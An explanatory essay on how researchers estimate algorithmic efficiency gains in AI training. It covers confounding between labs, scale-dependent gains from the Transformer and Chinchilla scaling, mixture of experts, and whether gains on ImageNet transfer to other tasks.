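In an invented example, each doubling of effective compute adds one point to a model's score. Every lab doubles its efficiency and quadruples its compute from year 1 to year 2, and the better lab is always twice as efficient as the weaker one. An analyst sees each model's year, compute and score, but not the lab's efficiency.

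| Lab with larger runs | Model's lab | Year | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Weaker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Better | Better | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Better | Weaker | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Better | Better | 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 6 |
| Weaker | Better | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weaker | Weaker | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Weaker | Better | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
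| Weaker | Weaker | 2 | 16 | 2 | 32 | 5 |

If the better lab has the larger runs, a model with 4 units of compute scores 3 in both years, and the analyst concludes that algorithms have not improved. If the weaker lab has the larger runs, a model with 4 units scores 2 in year 1 and 4 in year 2. Within either year, four times the compute comes with only one extra point, so the analyst equates the two-point gain with sixteen times the compute and reports a 16-fold annual gain. The true gain is twofold in both cases, and the regression fits all the scores perfectly.

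Whitfill also ran a simulation using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 per cent when the correlation between a lab's algorithmic quality and its dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much labs are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking their exact size seriously.

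It isn't clear whether bias makes the measured rate too high or too low. Companies with the most data may also be best at using it, which would make the rate too low. But a company with better algorithms may stay ahead with less data, which would make the rate too high. Whitfill found one piece of evidence that it is too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' regression it is about 0.04. Because the rate is β_year divided by β, a value of β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high, and correcting it would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years.

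The factor of nine, which Whitfill presents only as a first pass, probably overstates the problem, because the two values of β measure different things. The experiments measure how fast loss falls towards the floor E, but Ho and colleagues' preferred version has no floor. If the floor is 1.7, a drop in loss from 2.00 to 1.97 is 1.5 per cent of the total but 10 per cent of the part above the floor, so the exponents would differ even without selection by labs. Leaving out the floor also shrinks the estimated effect of a year, and Ho and colleagues found that including it hardly changed the halving time.

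The objection still stands, and Ho calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper in Epoch AI's overview. Differences between labs are large enough to matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared algorithmic progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the whole period it covers, while some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Whitfill would prefer to address the problem with experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

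### Families of models with one recipe

Two later studies avoid part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute within families of models. One developer trained each family in the same way at several sizes, so differences between labs can't distort the estimate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also replaces loss on a body of text with a broader measure of capability. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which leaves no long series to study. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The paper then assumes that

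capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimated annual gain depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and an annual gain of 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a gain of 20. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 0.22 and a gain of 2.7 a year at the capability frontier. That figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one line to all of them attributes some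 of the algorithmic improvement to compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR called the time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, they estimated that the horizon grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454, so doubling compute makes it about 37 per cent longer.

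METR found that horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. To produce that growth alone, compute would have had to increase by a factor of 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14, each year. If compute actually grew fourfold a year, better methods must account for the remaining factor of 3.4, or 2.7 if it grew fivefold. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.5 from their own data, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 37. They regard the horizon measure as more relevant to the economy than text prediction, and it includes some of the benefit of post-training, but they advise caution because the exponent of 0.454 is based on only two model families.

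### Lines through one level of capability

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used twelve fixed thresholds, each a level on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgment was close to 60-fold.

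The twelve slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The line for index level 50 has two models on it, about a month apart. The line for level 45 has the same problem as Grok 4 and GPT-5: it starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and Anthropic matched it about a week later with what seems to have been far less. Errors in the compute estimates also matter more here than in a regression, because each line runs through the lowest figures and one underestimate can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year, before Scher corrected the estimates for a few models.

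A commenter on LessWrong argued that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both of which used unusually large amounts of training compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable, because its results varied so much with choices that should not matter. Even so, the two made similar forecasts. Scher expected that by September 2026, matching a DeepSeek model from a year earlier would take a twentieth of the compute, and the commenter expected about a thirteenth.

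Scher measured the *catch-up gain*, the fall in the compute needed to repeat a capability that some model already has. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and don't count the compute used to train the stronger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore leaves distilled models out of its main estimate. Scher kept them because later developers will in practice have stronger models to learn from. That is reasonable for forecasting how quickly a capability spreads, but the first transformative system will have no transformative model to learn from, so Scher's rate is likely too fast for the requirement curve.

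Lines through one level require fewer assumptions than a full statistical model because they don't use a formula for how capability depends on compute. But each line has only a handful of points and treats any difference between two labs as progress over time. A full model uses all the data and averages out many individual errors, but it depends on a formula that may be wrong.

### The current estimates

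| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, published version | Text prediction, pre-training only | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks, without distilled models | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks, some post-training | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
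| Scher | Catch-up on a benchmark index, with distilled models | 20 (overall judgment) | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

None of these figures separates the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. The statistical fits behind them also assume that the gain is the same at every scale, an assumption Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

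Ho argues that progress of several times a year is credible because different methods repeatedly produce estimates of that size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar argument from the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year, close to the estimates of training efficiency gains in vision and language.

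This agreement is real evidence, but the studies are less independent than they look. Erdil and Besiroglu also co-wrote the language study, which used nearly the same method. Scher and Whitfill et al. both took their compute figures from Epoch AI, and the LLaMA 3.1 family helps determine the slope in two of the estimates. An error in one of these shared inputs would affect several rows of the table.

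A forecaster should therefore use a wide distribution built from the logarithms of the annual gains. The average of Scher's twelve slopes is about 2,500 times a year, almost entirely because one slope is 30,000. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30 times a year. Ho's best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50, is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale because each end is a factor of five away, so a log-normal distribution with a median of 10 represents it well.

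Readers also need to know what each estimate measures. For example, *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, which mixes two quantities. The lower end matches Ho and colleagues' central estimate for pre-training, and the upper end matches Scher's weighted average for catching up, so the range is not a confidence interval for either.

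## Testing whether the gain depends on the size of the training run

Researchers have measured gains only in training runs at least ten thousand times smaller than 10³¹ FLOP, where Cotra's brain-sized anchors begin. A halving time from those runs applies to a transformative run only if better methods save the same proportion of compute at both sizes.

### How a gain can grow without new ideas

Suppose a model's reducible loss, the part above the floor, is proportional to C^(−a) under an old method and to C^(−b) under a new one. A run of C operations with the new method then matches an old-method run of k × C^(b/a) operations, where k is a constant. Dividing by C gives the efficiency gain:

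gain = k × C^(b/a − 1).

If a and b are equal, the gain is k at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute, and if b is smaller, it shrinks.

For example, if a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.25, where C is the new method's compute, so a run 10,000 times larger has ten times the gain. (Written as f(C), where C is the old method's compute, the same gain grows as C^0.20.) Suppose that all developers adopt the new method at once and afterwards change only their compute, which grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. Their gain over the old method then rises by a factor of 4.1^0.25, or 1.42, each year. An analyst who compares each year's models with the old method will report a halving time of about two years, even though the developers' method has not changed since the first year.

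A regression can produce the same error without directly comparing any model with the old method. In the example, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls by 0.10 × ln 4.1 a year. If the data mix old and new models and the fitted exponent is 0.08, the regression attributes only 0.08 × ln 4.1 of that fall to compute and the rest to the passage of time. Dividing the rest by 0.08 again gives a factor of 1.42 a year. With the correct exponent of 0.10, the regression would show no progress. The preferred regression of Ho and colleagues uses the same exponents for every model from 2012 to 2023, a period in which the basic design of the models changed.

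### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. They later revised their paper, and several results changed.

| Result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gain from all tested changes, small models | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Product of the separate gains | 16.7 | 21.7 |
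| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Share of the log gain from two scale-dependent changes | 89 per cent | 88 per cent |

Most commentaries quote the first version, which also extrapolated to 2025, giving a total gain of 21,400. A summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, repeats that version's figure of 91 per cent for the two changes' share in 2025. The abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, where Gundlach and colleagues presented the work in 2026, still gives 6,930. The figures below come from the revised version unless otherwise noted.

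The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. With an older activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, the model needed 17 per cent more compute. An older way of encoding word order raised the requirement by 44 per cent. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, back to its original place raised it by 87 per cent. An older rule for updating the parameters added 67 per cent, and older learning-rate schedules added less than 5 per cent.

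Multiplying these losses together overstated their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with four older components. The separate losses implied that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the switch from the LSTM, the leading language model design before the Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They attribute the gap to the older parts suiting one another. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so replacing one part at a time overstates the value of each invention.

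Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore probably overestimate total progress. Gundlach and colleagues found a second reason to expect this, which is that papers introducing an innovation report larger gains than later papers testing it. Their own small numbers are also uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted through many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7.

### Two changes that help larger runs more

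A gain of 7.9 is far less than 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gain was larger for larger models by comparing LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with Transformers. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The researchers trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to about 20 million on the same collection of web text, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute.

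The reducible loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for Transformers. By the formula above, the Transformer's gain grows roughly as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. With the rounded coefficients in the paper, the gain is about 6 for a Transformer trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP, 90 at 10¹⁸ and 1,300 at 10²¹. Ho and colleagues gave the Transformer a single value of about 60, which matches these curves only for a run between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP.

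The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. With a gap that small, the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one would be about 2.3 times larger at 10²³ FLOP than at 10¹⁵. Its advantage over LSTMs would grow more than a thousandfold across the same range.

The second change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most of any extra compute go into the model. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model and data should grow at about the same rate, a result known as the Chinchilla law. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment for this change, but assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule.

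By their formulas, a developer with 10²³ FLOP would have trained a model of about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens under the older rule. The Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The gain is close to 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two rules agree, and rises to 1.8 at 10²¹, 7 at 10²³ and 46 at 10²⁵. It is also above 1 for very small runs, so it is not a simple power of compute. The calculation applies in full only to developers who followed the older rule.

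Gundlach and colleagues converted compute into dates using the trend in the training compute of notable models, which grew about 4.2-fold a year. They then combined the gains from the two scale-dependent changes with the small gains from the ablations and a factor of 2 from the literature for a design called mixture of experts, which gave a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88 per cent of this total on a logarithmic scale, which they used because the gains multiply. That corresponds to a factor of about 1,270 from those two changes and 2.65 from everything else combined.

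A gain of 3,360 over the eleven years from 2012 is a factor of 2.1 a year, which halves the compute needed every 11 months. It falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small innovations might explain such a gap.

### How far the small runs can be trusted

The largest Transformer runs behind these curves used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷, according to Anson Ho's 2026 overview for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The first version of the reconstruction extends to 10²³ FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude further. That is still well below the largest runs today, because the trend for notable models includes many that are far from the frontier.

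Small changes in the exponents have large effects when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.75 to 2.6 times a year. When they changed only the exponents, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first test is fairer because the second also changes losses that they had measured. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

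The statistical error on each exponent is small, at most 0.001, but it doesn't account for the possibility that LSTMs could be trained better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few have tried with LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If better tuning helped the larger LSTMs most, the exponents would move closer together and much of the scale dependence would disappear.

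Extrapolating from models of 20 million parameters could go wrong in the same way as Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, which Chinchilla corrected. Later researchers traced that error partly to the use of small models, where details such as how to count parameters distorted the fitted exponents.

Other scaling studies have had mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech study by Droppo and Elibol that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. But they also cite Bansal and colleagues, who compared several designs, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, and found little difference in how loss fell with more data.

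The largest omission from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues is data. They didn't test it because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it, which makes loss hard to compare across datasets. They cite a claim of a tenfold efficiency gain for one carefully filtered dataset, and report that most common web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of each other. Better data might also change the exponents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by the research organisation Forethought, claims that filtering helps small runs but does harm when compute is plentiful. If so, some measured gains would shrink as training runs get larger.

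### The choice of reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts, each trained on more compute than the last, with no change in method. The series improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs. It is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress relative to them is zero. The rate changes from year to year if the baseline is Transformers scaled by the older rule.

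All three rates describe the same models correctly. But a forecaster would be wrong to read the 63 per cent as the rate at which researchers find better methods, because someone who already uses Transformers can't gain anything more by switching to them.

Fixed-threshold measurements are less exposed to this problem. Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet comparison kept the reference run the same size, so the rate they found reflects better networks rather than larger budgets. But it describes gains at a small scale, and a method that helps only in large runs would hardly affect it. Estimates for language models cover a period when compute and methods changed together, which makes their effects harder to separate.

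### Is the eight-month figure an artefact?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the eight-month halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues is mostly "a weird artifact of their methodology". Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025. Byrnes argues that the method would then show a tenfold improvement over those seven years even if researchers had changed nothing. Byrnes estimates that, excluding the Transformer, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. That rate gives a halving time of 32 months.

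A commenter on the post doubted that the regression would produce this error, because Ho and colleagues had many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute in different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should have shown no progress. Byrnes replied that the procedure wasn't mistaken but had odd properties that made its result easy to misunderstand.

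The commenter is right that the regression could learn the Transformer's true exponent from a large, varied dataset. But as the commenter also noted, date and compute are strongly correlated in the real data, which makes their effects hard to separate. An exponent that is only somewhat too low is enough to produce the error in the worked example above, and Whitfill's comparison suggests that the exponents in this regression may be too low. Scale therefore probably accounts for some of the eight-month rate, but nobody has refitted the data with separate exponents for LSTMs and Transformers to find out how much.

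Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, accepts that scale dependence probably matters but does not consider the argument a "slam-dunk". One reason is the length of the extrapolation. Another, given in the overview for Epoch AI, is that capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does. The first version's rate of 2.23 times a year is also far below Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, though his figure includes post-training.

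Ho illustrates the puzzle with GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Both are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the gain. If the million-fold figure is roughly right, most of it must come from data, post-training and how compute is divided between model size and the amount of training text.

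Direct comparisons at a fixed level of capability are also consistent with faster progress than the ablations show. The small model nanochat recently matched GPT-2's score on a set of benchmarks at about one six-hundredth of the cost, although Byrnes attributes much of the saving to cheaper hardware and better data. Another commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser said to double efficiency. A co-author of the paper replied that these fell outside the period it studied, which ends in mid-2023.

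### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have far more parameters than an ordinary dense model for the same compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues assigned this design a constant gain of 2, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the gain is larger than 2 and depends on scale, which would make scale-dependent changes even more important than Gundlach and colleagues found.

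One of Forethought's two sources is unusually strong because it tests its own prediction. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense models rises as a power of compute. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. Both runs were thousands of times larger than any that Gundlach and colleagues carried out.

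The other source, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), estimates a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising above 40 past 10²⁵. The second figure is an extrapolation, as the largest models tested had 3.7 billion parameters in total. The result contradicts earlier work by Clark and colleagues, who found that dense models overtake mixtures of experts as size increases. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so their larger models had too little data. When Krajewski and colleagues let the amount of data and the size of the experts vary, the gain grew with scale.

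The two estimates disagree about the size of the gain, and its growth may be slow. A gain that rises from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude of compute grows as C^0.06. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, that adds about 9 per cent a year to measured progress, compared with 63 per cent for the advantage over LSTMs. Even this slow growth means that the zero rate against dense Transformers is too low, since that rate relied on a constant gain of 2.

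No comparable measurement exists for post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, to help larger models more, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. It acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

### Consequences for a forecast

Forecasters who use effective compute assume that compute and efficiency are interchangeable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that this works only if algorithmic progress is the same at every scale. It summarises Gundlach and colleagues as finding progress of 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. It also asks AI companies to publish efficiency estimates at several scales.

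If training compute keeps growing about as fast as it did while researchers measured the rate of efficiency gain, a forecaster can keep using that rate, provided that the compute requirement is stated for the same old method. With the earlier exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, suppose that a target needs 10³⁰ FLOP with the new method. Today's largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so the largest run reaches the target in 6.5 years. Measured in the old method's compute and leaving out the constant k, the target is 10^37.5 FLOP and today's largest run is equivalent to 10^32.5. Effective compute grows by 4.1 × 1.42, or 5.8-fold, a year, which again gives 6.5 years. A forecaster who combines the new method's target of 10³⁰ FLOP with the old method's growth rate of 5.8-fold a year counts the same gain twice and gets 5.2 years.

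This mistake is easy to make with Cotra's model. R(2020) is the requirement under the methods of 2020, which already included the Transformer. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't lower that requirement again, but it still contributes to any rate fitted to language models from 2012 onwards.

A forecast in which compute stops growing can't use the measured rate. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, when compute was growing, with a gain of only 155-fold over the same years at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute constant lengthens the halving time from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer, so even 13 months is too short for a future without another change of that size.

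If compute stopped growing, the search for new methods could also slow. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The Chinchilla correction fits this account. Byrnes notes that the older rule did little harm until runs became very large, and that researchers found the error fairly soon afterwards.

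Scale dependence can also make a forecast too pessimistic. A method discovered after 2020 whose advantage grows with compute would save more compute in a transformative run than in the runs where researchers measured it. For example, the formula for the Chinchilla correction gives a gain of 7 at 10²³ FLOP but about 35,000 at 10³¹, although no one has tested it anywhere near that scale. Forethought adds that much larger runs might make entirely different methods worthwhile, in which case past rates would be weak evidence about future ones, which could be higher or lower.

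The same uncertainty affects rules that cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall depends on ever-larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer than they expect, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. A plan to slow algorithmic progress while runs continue to grow would be less effective, because larger runs would make the best methods easier to notice.

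## Judging whether gains on one task carry over to others

Even a rate that holds at every scale describes only the task on which researchers measured it. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra gave two reasons to expect the compute needed to train a transformative model to fall more slowly. First, large groups of researchers could work directly on narrow benchmarks such as ImageNet, but they can reduce the compute for a transformative model only by working on proxies, such as image classifiers and language models. Second, halving this compute might require progress on several partly independent sub-problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Cotra lengthened her halving times to allow for both, but expected some readers to think it more reasonable to shorten them.

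### Sub-problems that improve at different rates

Suppose a transformative model needs two abilities, each of which takes half of the training compute. The compute for one halves every year, and the compute for the other every four years. After t years, the fraction of the original requirement that remains is

½ × 2^(−t) + ½ × 2^(−t/4).

After eight years, the fast-improving ability needs 0.2 per cent of the original total and the slow one needs 12.5 per cent. Together they need about an eighth of the original total, so the requirement has halved three times. A forecaster who had measured only the fast ability would have expected eight halvings, and one who had averaged the number of halvings for the two abilities would have expected five.

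| Years | Requirement left | Halvings so far | Slow ability's share of what is left | Halving time at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent | 0 | 50 per cent | 1.6 years |
| 4 | 28 per cent | 1.8 | 89 per cent | 3.0 years |
| 8 | 12.7 per cent | 3.0 | 98 per cent | 3.8 years |
| 16 | 3.1 per cent | 5.0 | over 99.9 per cent | 4.0 years |

The halving time lengthens even though work on each ability continues at the same pace, because the fast-improving ability soon needs almost no compute. A slow-improving ability that initially needs little compute has the same effect, but later. If it starts at 1 per cent of the compute requirement, the total halves 7.3 times in the first eight years but only 3.3 times in the next eight.

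This arithmetic assumes that the total compute is the sum of the compute needed for each ability, as it would be if developers trained a separate network for each. If one network learned both abilities from the same computation, a single improvement could reduce the compute needed for both. The arithmetic also assumes that researchers don't change what they work on, but in practice many would probably switch to the ability that was improving more slowly once it accounted for most of the compute.

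In the long run, the training compute required falls only as fast as it does for the ability that improves most slowly. In Hernandez and Brown's data, translation, Go and Dota all improved faster than image recognition, so the compute needed for a target that required all four would eventually fall at the rate measured for image recognition on ImageNet. That rate would be too fast only if the target also required an ability that improves more slowly, perhaps one nobody has measured.

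Classical algorithms give an idea of how much such rates can differ. Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family gives exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list. They used the theory of how work grows with problem size to calculate how much work each new algorithm had saved. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because the first known method took exponential time.

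The median family improved by 6 per cent a year on problems with a thousand items, 15 per cent with a million and 28 per cent with a billion. These rates correspond to halving times of about twelve, five and three years. All three are much slower than the 68 per cent a year on ImageNet.

Sherry and Thompson were responding to a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which concluded that better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors "in many areas". The report's evidence came only from linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson warned that a few case studies are unlikely to represent the whole field, which also applies to ImageNet. But their survey can't be used to estimate how fast AI algorithms improve. It studies exact methods rather than trained networks, and some of the algorithm families it covers may have stopped improving because they had reached a mathematical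 limit.

### General techniques

If the techniques behind the ImageNet gain work equally well on all tasks, neither of Cotra's reasons is very strong. Hernandez and Brown credited the 44-fold gain mainly to five techniques they considered relatively task-agnostic.

| Technique | What it does | Evidence of its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Keeps the values inside a network in a stable range | Its inventors reported reaching an earlier network's accuracy with 14 times fewer operations |
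| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | Present in ShuffleNet and EfficientNet; no separate estimate |
| Sparsity | Leaves out many of the connections between units | GoogLeNet's gain of 4.3 over AlexNet |
| Scaling | Adjusts depth, width and image resolution together | A gain of 2.1 from resizing ResNet-50, and of 5 or more in the EfficientNet paper |
| Architecture search | Has a program try out many designs | EfficientNet's gain of 1.8 over ShuffleNet |

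Developers can use most of these ideas far beyond photographs. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* that most leading models for vision, language and speech now use the Transformer with only minor differences. A better Transformer could therefore reduce the compute needed for several sub-problems at once, which would make the two-rate calculation too pessimistic.

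But a technique that works on every task can still save much more compute on some than on others. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates of efficiency gain on other tasks with heavy investment and obvious progress, but thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks. They also attributed gains to techniques loosely, running a few tests of their own and otherwise relying largely on what the inventors credited, though they noted that inventors have an incentive to emphasise novelty. When they tried to train ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it learned nothing, so they could not measure that technique's share of the gain. Architecture search is the most doubtful of the five because researchers choose the resulting network for its score on one task, even though they can run the search on any task.

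### From ImageNet to other images

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6 to 80.8 per cent on 12 other image datasets, covering subjects such as food, birds, aircraft and textures. When they kept what the networks had learned from ImageNet and trained only a simple classifier on top, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99. When they continued training the whole network on the new images, the correlation was 0.96. When they trained each design from scratch on the new images, it fell to 0.55.

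Training from scratch is the closest test of what a forecaster needs to know, because it separates a model's design from what the model learned from ImageNet images. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new task was 0.86 on the larger datasets. On the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples, it was only 0.29 and not statistically significant. Better designs therefore helped reliably only when there was enough data to train them.

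The near-perfect correlation also appeared only after Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the networks with the same settings. With publicly available copies, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. A few training choices, including dropout, caused the difference, though they changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one per cent. When the trained layers were kept fixed, those choices lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. This supports Cotra's worry about direct optimisation, since developers had gained a little on the benchmark and lost a lot elsewhere. The loss was much smaller when the networks were trained further on the new images.

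Those 12 datasets all came from the web, as ImageNet did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose six that specialists had collected for practical purposes. They tuned 19 networks on each, from AlexNet to designs with 83 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The table shows how much the score on each dataset, out of 100, rose with each extra point of ImageNet accuracy among networks above 70 per cent.

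| Dataset | Subject | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in cells | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Wild animals | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Skin cancer | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Plant disease | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 0.00 |

On four of the six datasets, ten extra points on ImageNet brought half a point or less. The networks still had room to improve on at least the eye images. The winning entry in a public competition scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with doctors. With extra data and other improvements, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Varying the colours and shapes of the training images more raised the score by 0.03 on its own. EuroSAT had no such competition, so it is harder to rule out that the networks had reached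 the best possible score there.

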